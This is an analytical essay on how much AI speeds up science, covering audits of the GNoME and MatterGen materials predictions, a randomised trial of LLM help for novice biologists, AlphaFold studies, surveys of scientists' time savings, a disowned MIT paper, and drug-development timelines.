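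Until then, mistaken claims can spread faster than experts can correct them. *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, a review, came out almost two years after the critique and nine days before the correction. It still credited the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds and a 71% success rate.

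## Audits of computed materials databases

On the day the A-Lab paper appeared, Google DeepMind published a far longer list of compounds for such laboratories to make. Its program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and the company released about 385,000 of them as stable. Chemists and mathematicians have since audited the list and found radioactive compounds, exact duplicates, and many ordered versions of compounds that are probably disordered in reality.

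### How GNoME decides that a crystal is stable

The usual test of stability is a subtraction, and a negative result means that the crystal should not break down:

**decomposition energy = energy of the crystal − lowest energy of any mixture of known compounds with the same overall composition**

A prediction that a compound is stable depends on which competing compounds are already known. Suppose the only known compound of elements A and B is AB, with an energy of −1.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom relative to the pure elements, and someone proposes A₃B. The same atoms could instead form AB and leftover A, with half the atoms in each, for an average of −0.50 eV. If A₃B has an energy of −0.55 eV, it is 0.05 eV per atom lower than the mixture and joins the convex hull, the set of compounds for which no mixture has lower energy. If someone later finds A₂B at −0.80 eV, a mixture of A₂B and A averages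 −0.60 eV, and A₃B is no longer on the hull.

The usual way to calculate these energies is density functional theory (DFT), an approximation to the quantum mechanics of electrons. A feature in *Nature* explains that most academic laboratories can afford DFT for a handful of compounds, but surveying millions would cost far too much. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe how GNoME reduced the number of calculations:

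1. Software proposes crystals, mostly by replacing some or all atoms of one element in a known crystal with another element. This produced more than a billion candidates. A second method starts from a chemical formula and tries 100 random arrangements of its atoms.
2. A neural network estimates each candidate's energy from its atoms and the distances between neighbours.
3. DFT checks the most promising candidates and lets their atoms settle into the positions with the lowest energy.
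4. Stable crystals join the list. All the DFT results become training data for the next round.

After six rounds, the network's typical error had fallen from 0.021 to 0.011 eV per atom. The share of checked candidates that proved stable rose from under 6% to over 80% when the network was given the proposed structure, so each stable crystal needed about one-thirteenth as many DFT calculations. This is a large and well-documented speedup of the prediction stage.

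The figure of 2.2 million counts crystals calculated to be stable relative to the compounds in earlier databases. When the new crystals were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained on the hull. Merchant and colleagues repeated some of the calculations with a more accurate version of DFT, and 84% of the compounds with two or three elements were still calculated to be stable, compared with 90% in the Materials Project.

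### Where the 800 years came from

DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), called the 2.2 million crystals "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". According to the announcement, earlier computational projects found 28,000 new stable materials in a decade, or 2,800 a year. The 800-year figure appears to come from dividing 2.2 million by that rate, which gives 786.

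But the 28,000 figure includes only crystals on the hull, which most of the 2.2 million are not. The comparable GNoME figure is 381,000, which would take 136 years to find at the same pace. That pace was also out of date. Merchant and colleagues report that the number of stable crystals found by others grew from 35,000 in 2021 to 48,000 in July 2023, or about 6,000 a year.

| GNoME crystals counted | Baseline pace, per year | Years of work |
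|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million | 2,800 | 786 |
| 381,000 | 2,800 | 136 |
| 381,000 | about 6,000 | about 60 |

Sixty years of calculations is still a remarkable result for one project. But the baseline is also calculations, so none of these figures measures how many years of laboratory work GNoME saved.

Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures, which is the best evidence that the predictions can be right. GNoME started from databases as they stood in 2021, and Merchant and colleagues found the matches among experimental results that other researchers had added to the ICSD, the catalogue of known crystals. Those researchers worked without GNoME's help, so it saved them no time. The 736 are only 0.2% of the stable list, but the success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the other structures chemists have tried and failed to make.

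### What two chemists found in the list

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the first 250 of about 2,000 GNoME entries on the Materials Project's website, then ten random entries from the full list. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024), they reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

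Some entries were clearly useless. More than 18,000 contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in tiny amounts. Another 23,529 contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these made up 11% of the list. One entry, TbSmF₃₀, had so much fluorine that its structure included loose fluorine molecules, which the chemists thought highly improbable at normal pressure.

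A larger problem was compositional disorder, which had also led to errors at the A-Lab. GNoME often assigned separate positions to elements so alike that they would almost certainly mix at random. One of the ten random entries was Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁. Hafnium and zirconium are chemically very similar, and niobium would probably mix with them. Counting all three as one metal reduces the formula to Zr₄Ir₂N, a compound that chemists reported in 1967.

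Cheetham and Seshadri also found signs of this problem across GNoME's whole list. When similar atoms get separate positions, a crystal loses some of its symmetry. The list's four most common symmetry types, which account for 35% of its entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types in the ICSD lacks such a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of known crystals. The calculations are for absolute zero, and real crystals sometimes become less symmetrical when cooled, but the chemists saw no evidence of this in the entries they examined.

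Cheetham and Seshadri matched all ten random entries to structures in the ICSD. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than 74% of the list had such matches, ten out of ten would happen less than 5% of the time. A known structure with different elements can still be a new compound, and sometimes a valuable one. They were impressed that GNoME had found a new composition in a well-known family of alloys, and they thought its overall compositions were credible. But they objected to calling the listed compounds materials, because these were only proposed and had no demonstrated use.

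GNoME's test for novelty helps explain the result. To avoid repeats, the program rejected a substitution if its chemical formula was already in the Materials Project or another large database. A disordered alloy has no single formula, so it can pass this test many times. For example, one group of GNoME entries has 20 positions for rare-earth atoms, filled with different numbers of dysprosium, terbium, yttrium and holmium. Four elements can fill 20 positions in 1,771 different proportions, so a program that compares formulas would count up to 1,771 discoveries where a chemist might see one alloy with adjustable proportions.

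### Counting the duplicates

The mathematicians Olga Anosova, Vitaliy Kurlin and Marjorie Senechal looked for entries that were the same as each other. In *The importance of definitions in crystallography* (2024), they sorted the files by the volume of the unit cell, the box of atoms that repeats to fill a crystal. Thousands of pairs had volumes that agreed to all eight decimal places. They then compared the lengths and angles of the cells, and finally the positions of the atoms. Anosova gives fuller counts in a set of slides, *Thousands of exact duplicates in high-profile structural databases*:

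| What counts as a match | Files with a match | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 2,311 | 0.6% |
| All numbers identical, though elements may differ | 3,248 | 0.8% |
| Same numbers when rounded to four decimal places | 4,243 | 1.1% |
| Same numbers when rounded to two decimal places | 18,228 | 4.7% |
| Same cell and atomic positions in ångströms, rounded to one decimal place | 43,624 | 11.3% |

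Files with identical text describe the same compound, so the duplicates are mistakes. Files with identical numbers but different elements are odder, because atoms of different elements differ in size and the DFT step should have moved them at least slightly. Some entries may therefore still have the geometry of the crystal they were derived from.

Kurlin's group compared GNoME with older databases using a method that ignores the unit cell, because two files can describe the same crystal with different cells. The method lists the distances from each atom to its 100 nearest neighbours, then measures how much two crystals' lists differ. With a tolerance of 0.01 ångströms, 2,454 GNoME entries had a match in the ICSD and 3,457 had one in the Materials Project. At 0.03 ångströms, the counts rose to 13,165 and 24,416.

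These matches ignore which elements the atoms are. One of Anosova's examples pairs GNoME's LiScPdPt with HfInCu₂ from the ICSD, though the two share no elements. Most chemists would call these two compounds with the same structure. Such pairs are common outside GNoME too. *Framework-Conditional Open Materials Generation* (2026) reports that about 18% of the crystals in MP-20, a widely used selection from the Materials Project, have exactly the same framework as another crystal in the set. A geometric match is a good reason to examine a prediction more closely, but it doesn't prove that the compound was already known.

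In December 2025, C&EN's *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* reported calls to retract the GNoME paper. It listed 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates, plus 43 groups of three and one group of four. The 1,224 pairs include those within the larger groups, so the figure agrees with Anosova's 2,311 files. The article also reported that more than 10% of the stable structures may be near duplicates of existing crystals. The closest figure in the slides is 11.3%, but that counts GNoME entries that resemble one another.

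DeepMind had answered earlier criticism in April 2024, telling the news site 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in the paper and that other scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. The paper also listed disorder and the difficulty of synthesis among its open problems.

The exact duplicates alone are a weak reason to retract the paper, since deleting the surplus copies would remove only 1,178 entries, or 0.3% of the list. The duplicates show that nobody ran a basic check before release, but they hardly affect the claim that GNoME expanded the number of known stable materials almost tenfold. Disorder threatens that claim much more, and nobody has yet counted how many of the 385,000 entries would remain if similar elements were treated as interchangeable.

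### When a duplicate matters

Kurlin's group has also found near duplicates in databases of real crystals, and the people who run those databases objected to the suggestion that all of these were errors. Johnson, Bruno and colleagues replied in *Duplicate Dilemma* (February 2026) on behalf of the Cambridge Structural Database, which holds more than 1.4 million measured structures. Chemists often measure the same crystal again at another temperature, with a better instrument, or to check an earlier result. The database has more than 90 measurements of one compound, ROY. Johnson and colleagues put the near duplicates at 0.62% of their database and argued that most are probably legitimate. They agreed that a database of newly predicted crystals is different, because repeats serve no such purpose there.

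Kurlin, in *Duplicate dilemma*, answered in April that two real measurements always differ slightly, so identical numbers suggest that someone copied the data. Kurlin also rejects any fixed tolerance, because if a difference of 0.01 ångströms doesn't count, a long enough chain of such differences can turn any crystal into any other. This is a sound argument for defining "the same" as an exact match. It also means that the share of near duplicates in GNoME has no single correct value, as the range from 0.6% to 11.3% illustrates.

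Duplicate entries also make it hard to add up the totals of different databases. *LeMat-Bulk* (2025), which describes a project to merge the largest databases, reports that over 40% of eligible Materials Project entries were also in Alexandria, another collection of computed crystals.

Checking for geometric matches is now fast. *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (2026) describes software that computed a geometric fingerprint for 170,513 ordered ICSD crystals in about 35 minutes on a desktop computer. At that rate, fingerprinting GNoME's whole list would take under an hour and a half. Widdowson and Kurlin (2025), in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, found close matches in the ICSD for all 43 of the A-Lab's claimed compounds within seconds. Software can find the matching crystals, but an expert still has to decide whether they are chemically the same.

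### MatterGen's one synthesised compound

Microsoft's MatterGen, published in *Nature* in January 2025, generates crystals that should have a property the user requests, such as resistance to compression, rather than listing everything that might be stable. It is a diffusion model, which starts from a random arrangement of atoms and refines it step by step into a crystal. Its developers chose one predicted material to make in the laboratory, a tantalum chromium oxide (TaCr₂O₆), and reported that the sample was a disordered version of it.

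In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that the compound wasn't new. Chemists had described a disordered tantalum chromium oxide with the same structure in the early 1970s, though with equal amounts of the two metals. The earlier compound was in the reference collection MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty, and ordered versions of it were in the training data.

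Juelsholt also reanalysed the developers' X-ray data. Their model of the crystal set the atoms' vibration to zero, which is physically impossible. In such a fit, an error in how much of each metal occupies a position can offset an error in the vibrations. With realistic vibrations, 43% of the metal atoms came out as tantalum, compared with 33% in the prediction and 50% in the old compound. The sample also seemed to contain 10% chromium oxide by weight rather than 2%. Juelsholt warns that the new composition could be wrong too, because the developers didn't describe their instrument.

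The developers wanted a bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals, and the sample came roughly close at 169. But the known compound reaches 181, so a search of the old literature would have found a closer match.

The dispute is partly about what "new" means. Nobody had reported the exact composition MatterGen proposed, but chemists disagree about whether another mixture in a known series counts as a discovery. Juelsholt would count one if the series was unexplored or the mixture had unusually good properties, and finds that MatterGen's meets neither condition. In their paper, MatterGen's developers had acknowledged the problem of disorder. Juelsholt didn't contact them before publishing the critique, so it does not include their response.

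Juelsholt found no other known compounds among MatterGen's public predictions, apart from some iron-based oxides that the developers had already flagged as probably disordered. One misidentified compound doesn't show that most of the predictions are already known compounds, but it was the only one the developers had made and tested.

### Five hundred years of synthesis

Even a perfect list would be far too long for chemists to work through. The A-Lab's corrected results come to about 2.1 compounds a day, so a laboratory working at that pace would need this long to make everything on GNoME's stable list:

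**385,000 compounds ÷ 2.1 per day ≈ 183,000 days ≈ 500 years**

This estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that every compound can be made and that the A-Lab would do as well with unfamiliar targets as with familiar ones. A hundred such laboratories could finish in five years if they had enough experts to check the samples. But if a better program predicted ten times as many crystals, the queue would be ten times longer.

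Filtering the list helps much more. Merchant and colleagues picked out several groups with possible uses:

| Group | Compounds | Time to make at 2.1 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stable list | 385,000 | 500 years |
| Layered compounds, for electronics | 52,000 | 68 years |
| Possible lithium-ion conductors, for batteries | 528 | 8 months |
| Lithium manganese oxides, for batteries | 15 | 1 week |

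Removing the surplus exact duplicates would shorten the queue by about a year and a half, while removing the radioactive compounds would shorten it by 54 years.

Progress depends on how often a laboratory makes something useful. If one compound in 1,000 were useful, a laboratory working at the A-Lab's pace would find one every 16 months. A database ten times larger but of the same quality wouldn't shorten the wait. If better selection raised the share to one in 100, it would fall to seven weeks.

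Database errors can also distort selection, especially when researchers pick only the most extreme candidates. In *Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry*, Chung and Lah (2026) report that more than half of the top metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals that can trap gases) in major computer searches are chemically invalid, partly because incomplete or disordered structures were converted incorrectly. Suppose 5% of a database's entries are errors, and half of those appear to perform superbly, while only 1% of the valid entries do. Errors would then make up 72% of the apparent top performers.

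GNoME's lithium conductors have a different weakness. Cheetham and Seshadri point out that the published examples contain elements such as tellurium and iodine. Compounds with these elements let lithium move easily but tend to break down at a battery's working voltage. A filter that tested only for conductivity would rank them highly.

Better simulation could improve selection, and may be GNoME's most useful contribution. Merchant and colleagues used GNoME's calculations to train a model of the forces between atoms, then simulated how ions move through 623 compositions the model had never seen. The model could identify which were likely to conduct well, with much less computation than simulations based on DFT. However, they checked the results against those slower simulations, and a real sample may behave differently. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*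 that data are too scarce and synthesis too complicated for AI to succeed without deep chemical knowledge.

### From a computed candidate to a working battery

GNoME's list contains compounds that may be useful. The 736 that other laboratories made include a new kind of optical material, Li₄MgGe₂S₇, and a possible superconductor, Mo₅GeB₂. But those laboratories found the compounds without GNoME, so their work can't show how quickly a prediction leads to a material.

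A better case is a search by Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an American government laboratory. In January 2024 they announced that they had used AI and conventional simulation to search more than 32 million candidates for a solid electrolyte, the part of a battery that ions pass through. About 80 hours of computing narrowed these to 18 promising candidates. PNNL's chemists then made and tested one of the best, a chloride of sodium, lithium and yttrium that could use up to 70% less lithium than existing electrolytes, and built a working prototype battery. The whole project took less than nine months.

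The electrolyte would fail a strict test of novelty, since it is a mixture of two known compounds, and the lithium one was already a well-known electrolyte. That matters little if the mixture saves lithium and works well. The prototype showed that the mixture can carry a current in a battery, but not how well it would compete or how long it would last.

The 80 hours of computing made up about 1% of the nine months. The rest included preparing the search, choosing among the final candidates, making the compound, measuring its structure and conductivity, and assembling the battery. An instant search would have produced the prototype about three days sooner.

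## Surveys and trials of scientists who use AI

Another way to measure AI's effect on research is to compare scientists who use it with scientists who don't. A randomised trial is the best design because chance decides who gets the AI, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't is weaker, since those who chose it may have been more productive anyway. Asking scientists how much time they think they save is weaker still. But the largest randomised trial in a real biology laboratory tested beginners, and what we know about professional scientists comes from the weaker designs.

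### A randomised trial with beginners

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants came to a laboratory for four hours every weekday for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to only the internet. Both groups received safety training, but nobody showed them how to do the experiments or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

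The main test was a sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and getting cells to produce a virus. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could help untrained people learn skills they might misuse, but the results are also evidence of how much AI helps with laboratory work in general.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the sequence. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than that. At the success rate they saw, they would have needed about 320 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling, four times as many as they had.

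The easier tasks are more informative. With AI, 69% of participants grew the cells, compared with 55% without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. That average counts people who never succeeded as if they took until the end, so part of the six-day difference reflects the higher success rate. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks after the trial, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but the steps aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Together, these results make a modest benefit seem more likely than none.

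The models were good at giving step-by-step instructions for growing cells. They were worse at explaining how to assemble DNA, often giving wrong sequences or recommending the wrong chemicals. People with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but both groups asked for the right materials about equally often. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

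Trained biologists might have benefited more or less than the beginners did from the same models. Experts can recognise a wrong DNA sequence, ask more precise questions, and carry out good advice more skilfully, but they already know much of what the models told the beginners. The trial gave everyone the same fixed goals, so it didn't test whether AI helps scientists choose better experiments, which is where Amodei expects much of the gain.

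Newer models could also change the result. The participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Today's models are much better, and a better model can correct the errors in DNA sequences. It can't give a beginner manual skill, although a robot or a camera that spots mistakes might make that skill less important.

### AlphaFold and the number of new protein structures

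AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures, provides a test of AI with professional scientists. Finding a protein's structure used to take months or years of costly experiments, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins, which scientists could download instead of doing months of work. This is one of the largest speedups of a single research stage in biology.

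Economists can use the sudden release of AlphaFold's predictions to look for a change in what scientists did next. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that the rate at which researchers determine structures by experiment has stayed almost the same. This is better evidence than a comparison of users with non-users, because individual laboratories didn't choose when the predictions arrived. But the unchanged rate is hard to interpret, because a good prediction can make one experiment unnecessary and make another, previously too difficult, possible, and the two effects might have cancelled out.

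A second study, by the Innovation Growth Lab (2025), found more favourable results for AI. The group, which researches innovation policy, analysed 5 million scientific papers, clinical articles, patents and protein structures, and compared work linked to AlphaFold with ordinary structural biology and with other important advances from the same period. Google DeepMind (2025), which supported the study, reports that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures.

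Scientists who quickly adopt any important new method are probably more productive than average. Comparing AlphaFold's users with the second group, who took up other advances, removes some of that difference. It can't remove all of it, because a laboratory with more money, better microscopes or more ambitious students could both adopt AlphaFold early and produce more structures. Innovation Growth Lab describes its results as associations.

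The two findings don't necessarily conflict. If AlphaFold's users had been producing a fifth of all structures, a 40% increase in their output would raise the total by only 8%, which might be hard to tell from ordinary variation. If they had been producing half, the total would rise by 20%, which would be hard to miss. The 40% also refers to novel structures, and scientists could have produced more of those by spending less time on proteins similar to known ones. Google DeepMind says that users' structures are more likely to differ from those already known. Crediting AlphaFold with the whole 40% would be too generous, but a shift towards harder or less familiar proteins seems plausible.

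Neither study shows that AlphaFold made little difference to biology. The predictions are useful in themselves, and a count of experiments leaves out researchers who no longer need to do one. Google DeepMind reports that research linked to AlphaFold is twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles as typical structural biology research. That suggests medical researchers are interested in the work, but it doesn't show that the work has led to treatments.

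### What seven hours a week amounts to

The best-known figure for the time AI saves scientists comes from a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, reported in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). The average time saved was just under seven hours a week, and nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. The research team came mostly from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT.

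That average covers only the scientists who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) reports that they made up about three-quarters of the total and that the exact average was 6.9 hours. If the others saved nothing, the average for everyone was about 5.2 hours.

Scientists spend some of the saved time checking what the AI produced. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu says 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If everyone saved the same amount of time, checking would take up at least 16% of it. It isn't clear whether the scientists had already subtracted checking time when they estimated their savings, so the table shows the speedup both ways.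 It assumes a 40-hour week, so the speedup is 40 divided by the hours the same work now takes.

| Who and what is counted | Hours saved per week | Share of the week | Implied speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists who save time | 6.9 | 17% | 1.21 |
| All scientists surveyed | 5.2 | 13% | 1.15 |
| All scientists surveyed, less the minimum for checking | 4.4 | 11% | 1.12 |

Many scientists work more than 40 hours a week, which would make the speedup smaller. Saving the full 6.9 hours in a 50-hour week would imply a speedup of 1.16.

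The typical scientist may also save less time than the average. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American adults in all kinds of jobs, found that 9% of workers accounted for more than half of the hours saved. If scientists are similar, a few heavy users pull the average up.

The sample could also exaggerate the savings. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, groups of people who have signed up to answer surveys, and that frequent AI users may be overrepresented. A more basic problem is that nobody timed the work, so a scientist who says AI saved seven hours is guessing how long the same tasks would have taken without it. Some of those tasks might never have been done without AI, such as a literature search that seemed worthwhile only because it took ten minutes. Counting the hours that search would once have taken overstates the saving.

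Records of what scientists ask AI to do don't depend on anyone's memory, but they can't show how much time anyone saved. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. In Google's records, the most common use was data analysis and modelling, which made up about 42% of research conversations with its Gemini model, according to Sina. The two companies have different users and may sort their messages differently, but the most common uses in both sets of records are desk work.

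Experiments have gained much less. Researchers in many fields spend nearly eight hours a week on physical experiments and collecting data. If all of the 6.9 hours saved came from the other 32 hours of the week, desk work would now be about 1.3 times as fast. Scientists put roughly a fifth of the saved time back into experiments and data collection, or about 1.4 hours, which gives them 17% more time at the bench. The extra time helps only where a lack of staff was holding up the experiments, not where the scientist was waiting for cells to grow or for a turn on a shared instrument.

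The answers about unfinished work fit this pattern. Codreanu and colleagues found that 41% of scientists had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while 25% had a smaller one. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. The growing backlog resembles the queue of computed materials that nobody has made, but it's less certain that AI caused the backlog. The survey had no comparison group, and scientists may also have more untested ideas because they have less money for experiments or fewer assistants.

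A longer list of ideas would still be valuable if the best ones were better than before. In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu says the study didn't look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. It is somewhat concerning that nearly half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, while fewer than three in ten said it made them more willing to take on risky ones. But more than 60% thought AI was broadening research and making it more ambitious. Scientists may judge their own work better than trends in their field, so their answers about their own projects probably deserve more weight.

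More than 80% of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey thought their own or their laboratory's output had risen in the past three years, and 98% of those in Liao and colleagues' survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Everyone in the second group had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so their optimism isn't surprising. A forecast from people who know the work has some value, but it can't confirm another forecast such as Amodei's.

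### The study that MIT disowned

A paper posted in November 2024 seemed, for about six months, to provide much better evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, described an American company with more than 1,000 researchers that had supposedly introduced an AI tool for designing materials to its teams in random order. Researchers with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI.

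Many people believed the paper's findings. *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* all covered them, according to Futurism. The paper had "floored" professors in the field, according to Gizmodo's *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI*. It was submitted to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading economics journal, but no journal had published it.

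Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists thanked in the paper, became concerned about its validity and alerted the university, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public discussion. In MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, Acemoglu and Autor noted that other researchers were already discussing the paper extensively. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), published 16 days before the announcement, now carries an editor's note because it cited the study. MIT said that privacy law and its own policy prevented it from disclosing the review's findings, so the public doesn't know exactly what was wrong.

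The paper's figures should no longer be used as evidence, even as a rough guide. The reported gain shrinks from 44% at discovery to 17% at the product stage, as one would expect if AI sped up the early stages but not the later ones. That pattern probably made the paper more convincing, but its plausibility doesn't make it reliable if the data can't be trusted.

No other study here has the design claimed for this one, in which experienced scientists in a working laboratory were randomly assigned AI and their results were tracked through to products. Hong and colleagues used random assignment but tested beginners on set tasks. The AlphaFold studies cover professionals, but only one tool and mostly one kind of output, and Codreanu and colleagues relied on scientists' own accounts. We therefore have no trustworthy experimental estimate of how much AI increases the output of professional drug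 or materials researchers.

A large company could randomly assign AI to some of its teams and compare how many products the teams with and without it produced, but products take years to appear. By the time the company had the result, the AI it had tested would be several generations old.

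## From faster stages to faster progress

No experiment has reliably measured how much AI raises the output of professional drug researchers, so the best estimate of its overall effect comes from combining the usual length of each stage in Paul and colleagues' model with companies' reports of how much AI has shortened some stages. The resulting speedup is good evidence about how fast medicine is advancing today, but much weaker evidence about what superhuman AI could do, and weaker still about technologies that don't need testing on patients.

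### How much faster the whole path gets

Insilico takes an average of 13 months from project start to candidate, compared with 54 months in the model, though familiar targets and good funding probably account for part of the saving. If every later stage takes as long as before, the whole path falls from 162 months to 121, a speedup of 1.3. Finding the candidate instantly would raise the speedup to 1.5. If AI also eliminated the year of safety studies before human trials, the path would still take eight years, a speedup of 1.7. A tenfold speedup would require the whole path to take about 16 months, which is less than Phase I alone takes in the model.

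These results depend on how long the stages take without AI. *Accelerating Therapeutics for Opportunities in Medicine* gives the same estimate as the model for the time before human trials, five and a half years, but estimates for the trials vary more. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Schiller, who has co-written proposals for reforming the FDA, put the average time from the start of Phase I to the marketing application at nine years, compared with six and a half in the model. With that figure, the whole path would take 16 years. The model also leaves out the search for a target, so the last column of the table adds an assumed five years for that.

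| What AI changes | Model (13.5 years) | Longer trials (16 years) | Target search included (18.5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate found in 13 months | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Candidate found instantly | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| No time at all before human trials | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Trials and approval in one year, nothing else faster | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Trials and approval in one year, candidate in 13 months | 4.4 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
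| Total time allowed for a tenfold speedup | 16 months | 19 months | 22 months |

The speedup based on what AI companies have reported hardly changes with the assumptions. The speedup from eliminating all work before human trials changes more, mainly because people disagree about how much of the earlier biology to count. But eliminating that work would produce a tenfold speedup only if it took 72 years today. Some treatments rest on decades of basic research, where Amodei expects the largest gains, but no company would count 72 years of work as one drug project.

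### Why medicine has not sped up yet

The number of new drugs approved each year is still around 50, and no drug labelled as AI-discovered has reached the market, according to Transformer, a publication about AI. That alone proves little, because drugs take a long time to develop. Insilico nominated rentosertib as a drug candidate around the start of 2021 and doesn't expect approval until 2030. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI*, a deliberately one-sided essay, makes a similar point about drugs now in trials.

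Older technologies have a longer record. McCarty reports in *Levers for Biological Progress* that the cost of reading a human genome fell about 140,000-fold, from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. Yet drug approvals per year did not meaningfully increase. Scannell and Bosley (2016) report in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that the inflation-adjusted cost of each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. Drugs also became more likely to fail in trials than in the 1970s. Scannell and Bosley conclude that either something powerful cancelled out the technical gains or many of the gains were illusory.

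Elliot Hershberg, who invests in young biotech companies, accepts this history but draws a more hopeful lesson from it in *AI Versus Eroom's Law* (The Century of Biology). He writes that drugs are two to three times as likely to succeed when human genetic evidence supports how they work, and that biological drugs such as antibodies succeed about twice as often as small molecules. A new technology can therefore improve the odds for the drugs that use it while the industry's average gets worse. AI may do the same, but so far AI-enabled drugs have succeeded in Phase II at a similar rate to other drugs.

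The evidence is strong enough to say that AI has shortened one early stage but has not yet made medicine as a whole advance noticeably faster. Whether it could do so depends on what happens to the later stages.

### Many projects at once

An overall speedup of 1.3 doesn't limit how many drugs companies can develop at the same time. Amodei expects "massive parallelism" to make up for much of the delay in each project. A simple formula shows how far it could. Suppose powerful AI arrives and companies immediately start m times as many projects as before. For the first L years, where L is the time from the start of a project to approval, the only drugs to arrive are those already in development. After that, drugs arrive m times as fast. Over a period of W years, measured in ordinary years' worth of approvals:

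**progress = L + m × (W − L)**

The formula applies when L is shorter than W. It assumes that AI doesn't help the projects already under way and that the additional drugs are as good as ordinary ones. The table uses a ten-year period, the longer end of Amodei's forecast.

| Years from start to approval | Progress with ten times as many projects | Increase in projects needed for 50 years of progress | Increase needed for 100 years |
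|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 10 years | Impossible | Impossible |
| 8 | 28 years | 21 times | 46 times |
| 4 | 64 years | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 91 years | 5 times | 11 times |

Parallel work can therefore deliver a compressed century even if no single drug is developed ten times faster, but only if the total time per drug falls well below ten years. At today's best speeds, parallel work wouldn't help within the decade, because a project that finds its candidate in 13 months still takes ten years in total. The formula also counts only drugs that reach patients, while Amodei's forecast includes tools and basic discoveries, which need no approval and could multiply sooner.

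Additional projects also need patients. Only about 7% of adults with cancer join a trial today. Ten times as many trials of the same size would need about 70% of them, and 46 times as many would need each adult with cancer to join more than three trials on average. Better drugs would ease the shortage, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. Effects about seven times as large would offset even the 46-fold increase. So running this many projects in parallel is plausible only if the drugs are also much better.

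Money is another limit. Fortune (2026) puts the cost of a new drug at more than $2 billion, so 500 approvals a year would cost over $1 trillion. The Century of Biology notes that other estimates range from $161 million to $4.54 billion because analysts disagree about whether to include failures and the cost of capital. Cheaper discovery would help only a little. A report for the US health department puts work before human trials at 7% of direct spending, while *Accelerating Therapeutics for Opportunities in Medicine* puts it at about a third of the total cost. If that work became free, the same budget would pay for 1.1 to 1.5 times as many drugs.

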